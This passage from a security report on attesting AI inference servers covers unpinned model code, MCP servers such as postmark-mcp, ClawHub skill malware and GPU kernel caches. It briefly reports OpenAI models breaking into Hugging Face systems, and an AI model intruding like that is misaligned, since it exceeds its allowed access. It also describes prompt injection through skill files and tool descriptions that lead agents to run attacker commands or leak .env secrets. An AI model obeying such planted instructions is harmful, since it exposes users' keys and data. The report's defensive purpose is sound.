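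The pin therefore protects against a repository owner who changes the code later, but not against someone who controls the server or a company's internal mirror. An attacker could plausibly gain such control. Mascellino reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's production systems days before Zafran published its findings, but does not report that they altered any models.

An operator who does not want to trust the server can fetch the repository with git, which recomputes the hash of every object it receives, and Git LFS, which checks the SHA-256 hashes of large files. Git itself usually uses the older SHA-1 function, and researchers have constructed pairs of different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A list of SHA-256 hashes in the measured image avoids that weakness and works with any download tool.

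### Hashing more than the weights

Such a list has to include config.json and any Python files beside it, because a hash of the weight files doesn't cover them. An operator who wants to prove which model is running may think first of the weights, which are the largest files and the most expensive to produce. Model publishers now mostly store weights in the safetensors format, which holds only numbers and descriptions of them, unlike the older pickle format, which could run code when a program opened it.

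Suppose a repository has three files, with hashes *c* for config.json, *p* for modeling_x.py and *w* for the weights. An operator could record either of two values:

weights only = w
whole snapshot = Hash("config.json" || c || "modeling_x.py" || p || "model.safetensors" || w)

If an attacker adds a line to modeling_x.py that sends every prompt to another machine, *p* changes but *w* does not. The first value is still correct, and the model may give the same answers as before, but the second value changes. The second value would also change if the attacker edited only config.json to point to a different file.

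The check must also reject files that are not on the list, since an attacker can add a file without changing any existing one, as in the None.py attack. Measuring the whole snapshot also covers other files that affect the model's behaviour, such as those that split text into tokens or arrange a conversation into a prompt. It still leaves out code from a second repository, which needs its own entry on the list.

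Transformers also copies Python files from the downloaded snapshot to another cache folder and imports the copies. A program that hashes the snapshot and then starts the server therefore checks different files from the ones that run, and the cache may already contain an old copy. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) reports that versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 save a repository's custom text-generation code to this folder before asking the user for permission to run it. If the user refuses, the code does not run but the file remains, and CERT/CC warns that a later, trusted load may use it. In a confidential VM, starting with an empty cache each time removes files left over from earlier sessions.

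The expected snapshot hash can go into the measured image, which makes the download a pinned fetch. Alternatively, measured startup code can extend a runtime register with the hash before it loads the model. One image can then serve several models, and the verifier can see which model each machine loaded. Linux IMA can also record the individual files if its rules cover files that Python reads, not only programs that the kernel starts.

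### Why operators still turn the setting on

The three flaws concern servers with remote code switched off, but many operators switch it on because a model they want will not run otherwise. vLLM falls back on Transformers for models it does not support, and its instructions for a custom model from the Hub include `trust_remote_code=True`. When a model is first released, its code may be available only in its repository.

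Hugging Face scans every repository on its Hub for malware but still tells users to be careful. Red Hat recommends loading only trusted models and blocking access to untrusted repositories. Domain-name filtering cannot block only the untrusted repositories, because trusted and malicious repositories share the same site.

Operators can often solve the problem by waiting for the developers of vLLM or Transformers to add a model's code to their own package. The code is then part of the image, and the image digest covers it. Transformers now directly supports Kimi K2.5, one of the two model families in the third flaw. The operator still has to adopt a new version of the server and give verifiers a new reference value. vLLM changes quickly. Its *Release v0.28.0* alone contains 584 commits from 270 people. Native support can also be incomplete. Both files in the third flaw were vLLM's own code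 for those models, yet each still loaded a component through a call that allowed Python from the model's repository to run.

An operator who cannot wait can vendor the Python files, which means copying them out of the repository, reviewing them, and building them into the image. In *Registering with Transformers Auto Classes for out-of-tree models*, a question on vLLM's forum, one operator describes connecting the files to the server by editing vLLM's registry file, which makes every upgrade slower. Registering the model from the main program avoided the edit, but the registration did not reach vLLM's separate worker processes, which then failed when they read the model's configuration. vLLM's plugin system, which runs registration code in every process, is meant for such cases.

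Once the vendored classes are registered, the operator can delete the auto_map entries from a local copy of config.json and leave trust_remote_code off. Setting the environment variable HF_HUB_OFFLINE to 1 stops Hugging Face's download library from contacting the Hub, so any download that an overlooked line still triggers will fail. The weights can stay outside the image on a read-only dm-verity disk, with the disk's root hash in the measured configuration.

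## Downloaded tools and skill files: postmark-mcp and ClawHub

An operator who has measured every package and model file may still let an agent download its tools. Many of these tools are MCP servers, programs that let an agent send an email, query a database or read a folder. Others are skill files, which may contain no program.

### How a configuration file starts a tool server

An agent's configuration lists its MCP servers and, for each one on the same machine, the command that starts it. The official Model Context Protocol guide to local servers shows how to give the Claude Desktop app access to a user's files, with a command like this:

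npx -y @modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem /Users/username/Desktop

npx comes with npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript. It runs a program from a package, and if the package is missing, it installs it first. The "-y" confirms the installation in advance. Leaving it out would usually change nothing, because npm's documentation explains that npx assumes the answer is yes when its standard input is not a terminal. An agent normally sends messages to a local server through standard input, so there is no terminal at which to ask.

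The command does not include a version, so npx may reuse a cached copy, or install the current release if there is none. uvx runs Python packages in a similar way. According to Astral's *Tools*, it uses the latest version on the first run and keeps using it until someone requests another version or clears or refreshes the cache. A laptop may therefore run the same release for months. A new confidential VM normally starts with an empty cache and installs the current release, so each restart can bring in a newer version.

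The configuration file can be part of the measured image and keep the same hash at every start, even when the program it launches changes. The execution policy in Confidential Containers does not prevent this, because it governs only requests from the host.

Such commands are common. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu et al., 2026) examined 2,660 agent setups in public GitHub repositories. Of the 1,063 with MCP configuration, 260 (24.5%) had at least one server package without a fixed version. The researchers read configuration files but did not run the agents, so they did not measure how often a server changed because its version was not fixed.

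Finding these commands before approving an image takes some searching. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found that 85.2% of applications keep their server list in a configuration file, but only 30.7% of those use the most common file name, mcp.json.

Adding a version to the command helps, but as with pip, the download is still not a pinned fetch, and the versions of the server's dependencies can still change. Kapner and colleagues recommend a lock file for the dependencies. An operator can also install the server while building the image and have the configuration start that copy.

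### One added line in postmark-mcp

In September 2025 the security company Koi found that postmark-mcp, an MCP server on npm, was stealing email. Postmark, a service that sends email for other companies' software, had an official MCP server on GitHub but had not published it on npm, as it later confirmed. An npm user called phanpak had copied the code and published it there under the same name.

Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates version 1.0.0 to 15 September and the last version, 1.0.18, to 17 September. Releases up to 1.0.15 sent email correctly. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) also dates to 17 September, added one line that blind-copied emails to an address at giftshop.club. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) lists every release from 1.0.16 onwards as malicious. The developer deleted the package after Koi got in touch, and it was gone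 from npm by 25 September.

An agent that started postmark-mcp on a new machine each day, without specifying a version, would have run a clean server on 16 September, a malicious one on the 18th and none on the 26th. Its configuration, and the attestation evidence that covers it, would have been the same on all three days.

Koi and Postmark both say the attacker built trust over 15 versions. The dates leave about two days for this, so users probably trusted the package more for Postmark's name than for its record of harmless releases.

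Nobody has established how much email the server copied. Koi estimated 3,000 to 15,000 messages a day by assuming that a fifth of roughly 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each at a different organisation that sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643 downloads, including the clean versions, and download counts usually include mirrors and security scanners. In the version 1.0.18 code that Snyk published, only the tool for ordinary emails adds the extra address, not the tool for template-based emails, although Koi describes the server as copying every email.

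The agent could hardly have noticed the blind copies. The email tool's declared inputs include no blind-copy field, and its reply after sending contains only a message number, the recipient and the subject. The server also reports its version to clients as 1.0.0, a constant that nobody had updated. A network filter would probably have let the copies through, because the agent's machine contacted only Postmark's real service, which then delivered them.

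### Servers that run elsewhere

Some MCP servers run on their provider's machines, and the agent connects to them over the network. These servers send text into the confidential VM, but no program. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) explains that each server's tool names and descriptions automatically become part of the agent's prompt, so a dishonest provider can put instructions there. The paper's test server requested the full contents of the machine's .env files, where developers often keep passwords and API keys.

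Providers change these descriptions often. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of MCP servers, found that half of the servers with more than one version had changed what they advertise, two in five of them silently. Another 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. The census recommends that the public registry start keeping versions of tool definitions so that clients can compare the old definition with the new. This would expose an altered description, but it would not have caught the change in postmark-mcp, which left the tool's definition as it was.

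### What a skill file contains

A skill depends even more on text. It is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, written in ordinary prose under a short header with the skill's name and description. The folder may also hold scripts, an installer and a list of required packages. Agents typically keep the names and descriptions of their skills in the prompt, and read the rest of a SKILL.md when a task seems to need it. In some agents, the header can also list commands the agent may run without asking the user. Kapner and colleagues found overly broad permissions of this kind in 101 of their 2,660 setups.

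The largest public collection of skills is ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw, an agent that became very popular in early 2026. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March. Only 44.3% contained executable code, and the rest were text.

Li and colleagues describe how the text in SKILL.md leads an agent to run code. The file gives a command with a placeholder, such as one that runs a calculator script on "<expression>". The agent fills in the placeholder from the user's request or from something it has read. The software around the model then runs the command with the user's privileges and adds the output to the model's context.

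This software does not run a skill's installer automatically. But if SKILL.md tells the agent to download and run a script first, the agent may treat that as part of the task. Li and colleagues found 6.6 to 22.8 times as many risky installation commands in SKILL.md files as in installers, so a reviewer who checks only the installers will miss most of them.

Attackers exploited this in a campaign that Koi (2026) named ClawHavoc. The skills looked like ordinary tools for cryptocurrency, YouTube or Google documents, but their instructions had a "Prerequisites" section that required installing another program first. The skill itself contained only a link for getting that program. On a Mac, the link led to a public site for sharing code snippets. The snippet decoded to a command that downloaded a script, and the script downloaded and started Atomic Stealer, a program that collects passwords and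 cryptocurrency wallets.

Those programs were for macOS and Windows, so they would not have run in a Linux confidential VM. Two other skills in Koi's audit used a method that also works on Linux. They searched a betting market as advertised. But with each search, code around line 180 of the script also fetched a command from the attacker's server and ran it. When Koi queried the server, it returned a command that opens a remote shell.

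### What the ClawHub audits counted

Koi's audit was one of several. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, ran Snyk's automated detectors over the registry in the same week. *ClawdPwned*, a conference paper, assessed skills against a standard list of risks in language-model applications. Koc (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, collected the registry's own verdicts. Their results range from 0.3% to 13.4%, mainly because they counted different things.

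| Audit | Skills examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February 2026 | all 2,857 then on ClawHub | skills that Koi judged malicious | 341 (11.9%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, February 2026 | 3,984 | skills with a critical warning from a detector | 534 (13.4%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, February 2026 | 3,984 | skills that researchers confirmed by hand as malicious | 76 (1.9%) |
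| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | skills that looked likely to be malicious | 49 (1.9%) |
| Li and colleagues, March 2026 snapshot | 48,682 | honest authors' flaws that let the agent's input run as a command | 315 |
| Koc, June 2026 | 67,453 | skills with the registry verdict "malicious" | 206 (0.3%) |

All but six of Koi's 341 skills came from ClawHavoc, so the figure mostly reflects the size of one campaign. By 16 February Koi's total had reached 824, and the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills.

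Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed 76 malicious skills. This is a minimum, because they did not have time to review everything the detectors flagged. They counted a skill again if somebody had republished it under another name. The detectors caught 90–100% of the confirmed malicious skills, but this figure doesn't measure how many malicious skills they missed overall, because the researchers found the confirmed ones by reviewing what the detectors had flagged.

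The same scan found 1,467 skills with a warning of any severity, including warnings for problems such as careless handling of passwords. The headline of a blog post by Snyk (2026) describes these as 1,467 malicious payloads, although the post itself gives 76. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, likewise reports that 36.8% of skills on ClawHub are malicious, but that figure is the share with any warning.

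*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that Antiy CERT, a Chinese security team, had attributed an even higher number of malicious skills, at least 1,184, to twelve accounts by 5 February, 677 of them to a single account. This count is harder to explain because ClawHub had hosted only about 4,000 skills in total two days earlier. Antiy may have counted several versions of the same skill.

Koc's figure of 206 comes from a later period, when ClawHub had been screening skills and removing bad ones for months. The figure also depends on what the registry's scanners can detect, and Koc does not present it as an estimate of how common malicious skills are.

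### The registry's defences

At the time of ClawHavoc, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill on ClawHub without a security review. The registry then began screening skills with VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus engines, and with its own scanner, ClawScan. ClawHub blocks downloads of skills that these tools flag as malicious. In June 2026 it added NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which checks a skill's instructions as well as its code for risky behaviour.

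Some malicious skills still got through. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, describes five that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May 2026, but does not estimate how many others there were. In one, the attack was at the start of a README file, which the attacker had padded with 22 MB of filler because many scanners skip files that large. JFrog had disclosed this skill in March, but in mid-May VirusTotal still rated it clean and users could still download it. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

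The scanners also often give different results. For 81.9% of the flagged skills in Koc's data, only one of three scanners had raised the flag. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills and SkillSpector only 14. This is partly because VirusTotal looks for known malware in files, while SkillSpector warns about what an agent might do. Even so, the scanners don't give operators a simple yes or no. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that three scanners gave conflicting results for 23,702 of 61,990 skills. Other users provide little guidance, because 77.86% of skills had no stars and no comments.

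### Instructions that act as code

The operating system treats SKILL.md as a text file. When the agent's software reads it, the kernel doesn't start a program. The agent then often follows the skill using programs that were already there, such as Python, the bash shell or the download tool curl, all of which can be in the measured image. Even if an operator blocked every executable that did not come from the image, the agent could still obey a skill that tells it to read a key file and send it to a stranger with curl.

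A skill's hash is also a weaker guide to behaviour than a Python file's hash. The Python interpreter follows a file's instructions in a fixed way, while a language model writes commands that depend on the skill, the request and everything else in its context. Li and colleagues tested 200 flagged skills with a live agent reading content that contained planted instructions. The attacker's command ran with 48.5% of the skills, but it reached a flaw in the skill's own script with only 5.0%. In nearly all the other successful attacks, the agent copied the attacker's text into a command line, and its shell executed the hidden part before the skill started. The agent assembled the harmful command at runtime, so neither the image nor the skill contained it. Li and colleagues recommend that agent software stop passing skill arguments through a shell.

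A skill can also keep its most important content on a website. One of Unit 42's five cases, money-radar, gave advice on banks and brokers. Its SKILL.md told the agent to begin every answer by downloading a list of about 60 products from an outside site, and to always use the list's referral links. By editing the list, the publisher could change the advice of every agent with the skill installed without changing the skill's hash. ClawHavoc's snippet pages likewise let the attackers swap the malware without changing the published skill, as Unit 42 points out.

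Beurer-Kellner and colleagues scanned ClawHub and found that 2.9% of all skills, and 21% of those they confirmed as malicious, fetch code or instructions from outside. Legitimate skills do this too. The skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, runs every few hours, checks for a new version and overwrites its own SKILL.md with it. An operator who hashed the folder only at startup would soon have a hash of text that the agent no longer used. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that Moltbook's operator could hijack all 1.5 million users through these updates.

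A much larger group, 17.7% of skills, read web pages, forum posts or other third-party material. An agent may follow instructions it finds there, even though the material is in principle only data, so an operator cannot cleanly separate skills that download code from those that download information.

### Hashing a skill and judging it

A hash of the whole skill folder works for any language and raises no false alarms, but like any measurement, it does not show whether the contents are harmless. Judging whether a skill is harmless means predicting what an agent will do with it, and the scanners' disagreements show how uncertain those predictions are.

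However, a review is of limited use without a hash. If a company reviews a skill in March and the agent downloads it again in April, the agent may get a different text from the one reviewed, unless the download is a pinned fetch. *ClawdPwned* recommends such cryptographic integrity checks and a list of permissions for each skill. Neither the hash nor the review covers pages the skill links to.

For an agent in a confidential VM, it is safest to treat skills like the Python files of a model repository. The operator copies the approved skills into the image with any instructions they link to, removes the parts that update themselves, and stops the agent from loading other skills. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also advise developers to make skills self-contained and leave updates to the marketplace. The packages a skill needs belong in the image too, because skill authors do not publish lock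 files. Li and colleagues found that 49.6% of the skills whose dependencies they could resolve relied on a package version with a known flaw, although the agent's input could reach the flaw in only 3.0% of the affected skills.

This does not suit an agent that has to load new skills as it works. Its software would need to measure each skill when loading it and report the measurement to the verifier. Even an agent with a fixed set of skills will often need fresh information, such as prices or emails, which may contain planted instructions.

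## GPU kernels compiled or downloaded on first use

An agent whose packages, tools and skills are all in the image may still rely on an inference server that produces new code for the graphics processor (GPU) every time it starts. To generate a single word, a language model runs many GPU kernels, each doing one small job, such as adding two lists of numbers or multiplying two matrices. Inference servers often compile some kernels when they first need them, and may load others from an earlier run's cache or download them.

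### Why servers make GPU code late

A compiled kernel works only on certain hardware. Code for an AMD GPU does not run on an NVIDIA one, and code for one NVIDIA generation may not run on the next. The best code also depends on the number type, the shapes of the tensors (the arrays that a model calculates with), and options such as the number of threads that share the work. Compiling kernels for these combinations in advance takes space. FlashInfer, a library of kernels for language models, offers a package of precompiled binaries, and the file for version 0.6.12 is 447.5 MB.

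Red Hat's *Skip the JITters* (2026) gives another reason for JIT compilation, which produces machine code while the program runs. If an image has no compiled kernel for the GPU it runs on, the server has to compile one, which slows startup, and it fails if it has no compiler. In Red Hat's test with the Llama 3.1 8B model and two AMD GPUs, startup took 112 seconds when the server compiled everything and just over 62 seconds when it reused earlier results. Operators who start and stop servers as demand changes therefore want to keep compiled code. A confidential VM that starts with an empty cache has to compile everything again each time.

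### One kernel from Python to the cache

Many of these kernels are written in Triton, a Python-based language with its own compiler, unrelated to NVIDIA's inference server of the same name. An example kernel from PyTorch, the machine-learning library that vLLM uses, adds two lists of 98,432 numbers. Each copy of the kernel handles 1,024 numbers from each list, so the GPU runs 97 copies, and the last handles only the remaining 128.

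The compiler first translates the Python function into an intermediate language called Triton IR. This version is specific to 32-bit numbers and a block size of 1,024. It also records that the length of the lists is a multiple of 16, which helps the compiler speed up memory access. A list of 98,433 numbers would need another version because its length is not a multiple of 16.

The next form, Triton GPU IR, adds hardware details. On the Tesla V100 in the example, 128 threads share each block, in four groups of 32. Triton then translates the code into LLVM IR, the language of a widely used compiler project, and from there into PTX, NVIDIA's assembly language, where the addition becomes the instruction add.f32. An assembler then turns the PTX into a cubin, the binary that the GPU runs.

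Triton saves each of these forms, with a file of settings, in one folder of its cache. Red Hat's *Understanding Triton Cache* (2025) shows how it computes the folder's name:

key = Triton hash – source hash – GPU hash – options hash – environment variables
folder name = Base32(SHA-256(key))

The dashes only separate the parts. The Triton hash covers the compiler's version and core files. The source hash covers the function's text, argument types and constants. The last part includes only the environment variables that affect the result.

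When a program calls the kernel again, Triton checks whether TRITON_KERNEL_OVERRIDE is on and a separate override folder holds a replacement for this kernel. If so, Triton uses the replacement. Otherwise it computes the key and looks for the matching folder, unless another setting forces it to recompile. It loads the binary from that folder if the folder exists, and otherwise compiles the kernel and saves the result.

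The folder's name is thus a hash of the compiler's inputs, not its output. Editing one line of the kernel changes the name, so Triton compiles the new version. But if an attacker replaces the cubin in an existing folder, Triton loads the attacker's program, because the folder's name, unlike an image digest, doesn't change when the file's contents do.

### Compiling inside the guest

A verifier has no reference value for a binary that the guest compiled at runtime. Supplying one would be hard, partly because Triton can time several versions of a kernel and keep the fastest, so two identical machines may end up with different binaries.

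The verifier may not need a separate measurement of the compiled kernel if the measured image contains both the kernel's source and the compiler. The image digest then covers everything that determined the output, apart from the hardware and the inputs. Compiling known source with a known compiler gives about as much assurance as using a binary that the developer compiled earlier with the same tools. Unlike a package installed at startup, the new code is generated inside the guest.

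vLLM adds a step to this argument. By default, according to vLLM, it runs torch.compile, PyTorch's compiler, when a server starts for the first time. torch.compile traces the model's Python code, converts it into a graph of operations, and writes new Triton kernels that combine several operations. Even the source of these kernels is therefore missing from the image. Measured programs wrote it, though, so the verifier can still trust it, provided that the model's code and settings are measured too. An unpinned Python file from a model repository would break the chain here as well.

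The environment variables must also stay fixed. With the override setting on, Triton can run replacement code that its compiler did not produce from the measured source. Other variables move the cache to a different folder or, with a newer NVIDIA backend, switch compilation from PTX to another format. An execution policy like Parma's checks the variables a container starts with, so a verifier can rule out unwanted settings if no program in the container changes them later.

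Finally, the cache must start empty, and untrusted programs must not be able to write to it. Otherwise Triton may find a folder with the right name and skip compilation.

Compiling in the guest also requires more tools in the image. In a vLLM forum question, *Ahead of time compilation of "CUDA Kernels"?*, a user's log shows FlashInfer compiling its sampling code during server startup and failing because the image lacked the header file cuda_runtime.h. vLLM's FlashInfer integration checks for NVIDIA's compiler, nvcc, or the package of precompiled binaries, and treats FlashInfer as unavailable if it finds neither.

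### Reused and mounted caches

To avoid compiling at every start, an operator can copy the cache between machines or keep it on a volume that survives restarts. The vLLM guide to torch.compile recommends copying the whole cache folder into a deployment.

This is safe only if nobody can tamper with the folder. vLLM's *Security* explains that the server assumes its cache folders are "private and trusted" and loads their contents without any cryptographic check. Some of the file formats can carry arbitrary code, so anyone who can write to the cache may be able to run code in the server. By default, the cache is under ~/.cache/vllm:

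| Part of the cache | What it holds |
|---|---|
| torch_compile_cache | compiled models, PyTorch's graphs and Triton kernels |
| flashinfer_autotune_cache | FlashInfer's tuning results for the GPU |
| assets | downloaded files, such as those that split text into tokens |
| xla_cache | compiled code for TPUs, Google's AI processors |
| media cache, off by default | downloaded images, video and audio |

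vLLM picks a subfolder of torch_compile_cache from the server's settings and the source files that torch.compile traced, so a change to any of those files leads to a fresh compilation. As with Triton, though, the name does not depend on the compiled output.

Other caches lie outside vLLM's folder, so an operator who protects only that folder will miss them. In the forum log, FlashInfer wrote its compiled code to ~/.cache/flashinfer. Triton uses ~/.triton/cache if the operator turns off vLLM's compile cache.

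The host of a confidential VM usually provides any volume that outlasts the guest. Suppose a guest saves its compiled kernels on such a volume without integrity protection, and the host later changes a file in the cache. A new guest then starts from the same image with the same command and mounts the volume. Its server finds the expected folder and loads the altered file. The new guest's attestation evidence matches the first guest's unless something in the guest measured the cache.

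How much harm this does depends on which file the host changed. A malicious GPU kernel can corrupt the model's answers or copy data within the GPU memory it can reach, which may include prompts, but it has no direct way to open a network connection. Triton's cache also holds driver stubs, small libraries that Triton generates to load kernels and pass them their arguments. These run on the CPU inside the Python process, so an altered stub could do anything the server can do. Red Hat's *Protecting Triton kernel deployments with cryptographic signatures* (2026) calls the potential for outright exploitation of the cache unclear and stresses crashes and corruption instead, which seems too mild given what a stub can do.

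### Signing the cache

Red Hat has developed two experimental tools for sharing caches more safely, neither of which is part of its supported products.

Model Cache Vault packs a Triton or vLLM cache into a container image. The image's labels list compatible hardware, and the tool compares them with the machine's GPU when extracting the files. The operator signs the image with Cosign, a tool from the Sigstore project, and checks the signature before using the cache. In the startup test above, a small container extracted the cache this way before the server started.

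This format fits confidential containers well because the execution policy can name the cache image by its digest. The launch evidence then covers the cache until it is extracted. A signature alone would be weaker, since an older cache signed by the same person would also pass. After extraction, the files are in an ordinary folder, so the operator still has to keep other programs from writing there.

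The other tool, Triton Cache Extensions, checks signatures when Triton looks up a kernel. Triton lets users replace the component that finds cached files, and Red Hat's replacement searches a list of caches, some of which may require signatures. An operator runs the program to fill the cache, tests the result, copies the chosen entries to a new folder and signs every file with a private key. The operator can't sign the files during compilation because each entry lists its files' full paths, and moving the entry changes that list, which would invalidate the signature.

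Red Hat tested this with the vector-addition kernel on an AMD GPU. The engineers deleted the ordinary cache entry and ran the program, which used the signed copy without recompiling. They then overwrote one of the signed files with 4,096 random bytes, and the next run stopped with the error "Invalid signature". The damaged file contained assembly code rather than the binary that the GPU runs, so the check evidently covers the intermediate files too.

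The test shows that the tool detects corruption, but an attacker would have ways around it:

- The program created three cache entries, and the engineers signed only one. Red Hat sets aside the folders with driver stubs because Triton does not load them through the same mechanism.
- Triton checks the signature when it looks up the files, and a stub opens them afterwards by name. A process with write access could swap a file in between.
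- In Red Hat's example configuration, Triton compiles a kernel if the signed cache lacks it and stores the result in the ordinary, unsigned cache. Deleting a signed entry therefore causes no error.

The more serious limitation for inference servers is that vLLM and PyTorch mostly bypass the signature check. Red Hat explains that Triton wasn't designed as a library for other projects, so vLLM and PyTorch take its compiled files and load them with their own code. The check runs when they first call Triton, but afterward they read the kernel from their own cache, which Red Hat's tool doesn't protect. A server that starts with an existing vLLM cache may therefore load kernels whose signatures were never checked.

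### FlashInfer's downloads

FlashInfer's core package contains source code for many kernels but not their compiled binaries. FlashInfer's *Installation* explains that the package compiles or downloads kernels on first use. The downloads come from an NVIDIA server by default, but an environment variable can change the address.

Unlike the vLLM cache, these downloads have a hash check. A code change by jimmyzho (2025), a FlashInfer developer, shows how it works. The Python package contains the expected hash of a file called checksums.txt for each group of binaries. FlashInfer requests that file with its expected hash, reads the hashes of other files from it, and passes these on when fetching them. If *s* is the hash stored in the package, the chain is:

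image digest → FlashInfer package → *s* → checksums.txt → downloaded file

If the package is in the measured image and FlashInfer checks each of these hashes before use, the download is a pinned fetch. Someone who took over the server or redirected the address could then make the download fail but not substitute other code.

The host can still influence which kernel runs. On NVIDIA's Blackwell data-centre GPUs, vLLM can use a fast attention kernel from TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's own inference software. (Attention is the step in which a model relates each word to the others.) vLLM first sends a request to the download server, and uses this kernel only if it gets a successful response within five seconds. The host carries the guest's network traffic, so it can block this request and make vLLM use a different kernel without changing any file or measurement. Both kernels may be genuine, so this is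 less serious than a substitution, but a verifier cannot assume that identical machines run identical code.

Installing flashinfer-cubin, the package of ready-made binaries, removes this dependence because vLLM skips the request when it finds the package. A companion package, flashinfer-jit-cache, supplies kernels that FlashInfer would otherwise compile. vLLM's Dockerfile fetched this companion package in an unsafe way (CVE-2026-54232), so the build should pin its hash. With both packages installed, the image digest covers what FlashInfer describes as "most kernels". FlashInfer may still compile the rest at runtime, and an operator who wants to prevent this has to test the exact model and GPU before removing the compiler.

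### Kernels from the Hugging Face Hub

Hugging Face's kernels library downloads precompiled binaries from the Hub, which saves users from local builds that can take hours, according to Hugging Face's *Why kernels?*. A program calls get_kernel with a repository name, such as "kernels-community/activation", and a version number. The library finds the build that fits the machine's GPU, operating system and PyTorch version, downloads it and imports it as a Python module.

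The version number does not pin the code. According to Hugging Face's *Quickstart*, version=1 means the latest build on the branch "v1". The publisher must keep the functions compatible but can change the code behind them, so the same line in a measured image can later load a different binary.

The binary is also more dangerous than a cubin because it includes native CPU code. Hugging Face's *🤗 Kernels* (2026) warns that this code runs with the same privileges as the Python process that loads it. A malicious kernel from the Hub could read prompts, keys and files and send them over the network.

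By default, Hugging Face's library loads kernels only from trusted publishers, which are organisations the community trusts to act in good faith, and new publishers must apply for permission to upload. To load kernels from anyone else, a program must set trust_remote_code. For model repositories, leaving this setting off is supposed to block all Python code from the repository. For kernels, it blocks only untrusted publishers, so a trusted publisher's native code still runs. A verifier therefore cannot conclude from the setting being off that the server runs no code from the Hub.

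Attackers can also steal a trusted publisher's password or access token. Hugging Face addresses this with signing, also through Cosign, using short-lived keys. The check confirms that an approved GitHub workflow built the kernel. This would stop an attacker who had stolen only a Hub token, as the March attackers on LiteLLM had stolen a PyPI token, but not one who controlled the build pipeline, like the attacker behind LiteLLM's malicious version 1.107.0 in October 2026.

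In July 2026, however, the library did not yet check signatures when loading a kernel, because Hugging Face wanted to test the feature first. Hugging Face's *kernels*, which describes release 0.18.3 from November, does not mention such a check either, so operators should not count on one. They can instead run a separate command that, according to Hugging Face's *kernels verify-signature*, checks the signer, the signed description of the kernel and the hashes of the other files. Hugging Face's example shows a correct signature for one kernel and none for a build of flash-attn2.

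A program may load flash-attn2 without its developer knowing. According to the documentation for TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models, a request for "flash_attention_2" falls back on this Hub kernel if the ordinary flash-attn package is missing. An image built without that package, perhaps to save space, can therefore fetch native code at runtime. Setting USE_HUB_KERNELS=0 disables Hub kernels globally, according to Hugging Face's Transformers documentation.

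Developers who want these kernels can lock them. Hugging Face's *Lock kernel versions* describes a command that writes a kernels.lock file containing a commit and a SHA-256 hash for each build. Two functions load the locked version. If the kernel is missing from the local cache, get_locked_kernel downloads it, while load_kernel stops with an error. The guide does not state that either function recomputes the hash, so the lock file alone may not pin the fetch. It is safer to download the locked kernels while building the image and use load_kernel at runtime. The image digest then covers the binaries, and a missing binary cannot trigger a download.

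Even a pinned binary may not match its public source. Hugging Face builds kernels in an isolated environment and embeds the source commit in each one, so others can rebuild and compare them. But Hugging Face's *Security* describes full reproducibility as a goal the project is still working towards. It also tells maintainers never to accept a contribution that includes compiled files, which may be malicious even when the source looks fine.

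### What GPU attestation covers

NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs can sign their own attestation reports, but these reports do not cover the kernels that a program loads. According to NVIDIA, a verifier checks the fixed hardware configuration, the firmware (including the VBIOS, which is stored on the card), and the state of the hardware during initialisation. NVIDIA publishes reference values for these components with each driver and VBIOS build. Kernels have no reference values because they belong to the application, which may compile them long after NVIDIA released the driver.

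NVIDIA's "runtime measurements" describe a GPU's firmware and state, not the program it is executing, although terms like this suggest a wider scope. The GPU supplies the measurements while it is running, and *GPU Claims*, NVIDIA's list of the results a verifier receives, includes one for whether they match their reference values.

NVIDIA's "Driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, according to an answer in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. NVIDIA's attestation does not check the driver itself, which is part of the Linux kernel in the guest. The driver is normally on the guest's disk, so the launch digest covers it through dm-verity. If an operator installs the driver at startup instead, neither the GPU's report nor the launch digest identifies it.

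In the example of the altered cache, the GPU's report would therefore correctly identify a genuine GPU with approved firmware on both Monday and Tuesday, with no difference between the two. Only the guest can provide evidence about the kernels, by measuring each file before passing it to the driver. As with a model's Python files, IMA would record a cubin only under a rule that covers file reads.

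## Read-only systems: containers and Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Pinning and vendoring deal with one download at a time, so an operator who overlooks a single fetch is still exposed. A read-only system instead limits where new code can be stored or which code can run. The milder form is a container with a read-only root filesystem, which any Kubernetes user can set up. Apple goes much further with Private Cloud Compute (PCC), its servers for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. These servers use Apple's own hardware and run only programs from a list that Apple has signed in advance.

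### How dm-verity checks a disk

A read-only container first needs an image that the host cannot alter. dm-verity provides this by dividing a disk into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and hashing each one. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so 128 hashes fit in one block. dm-verity hashes those hash blocks in turn, and repeats this until a single block is left. For a disk of 8 GiB, the numbers are:

data: 2,097,152 blocks
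first level of hashes: 16,384 blocks
second level: 128 blocks
top level: 1 block
root hash = Hash(top block)

The hashes add about 65 MiB, or 0.8% of the disk. When a program reads a file, the kernel hashes the data block and compares the result with the hash stored in a block one level up. It then checks that hash block against the next level, and so on up to the root hash. Hash blocks that have already passed stay in memory, so reading nearby data takes less work. If any comparison fails, the program gets an error instead of the data.

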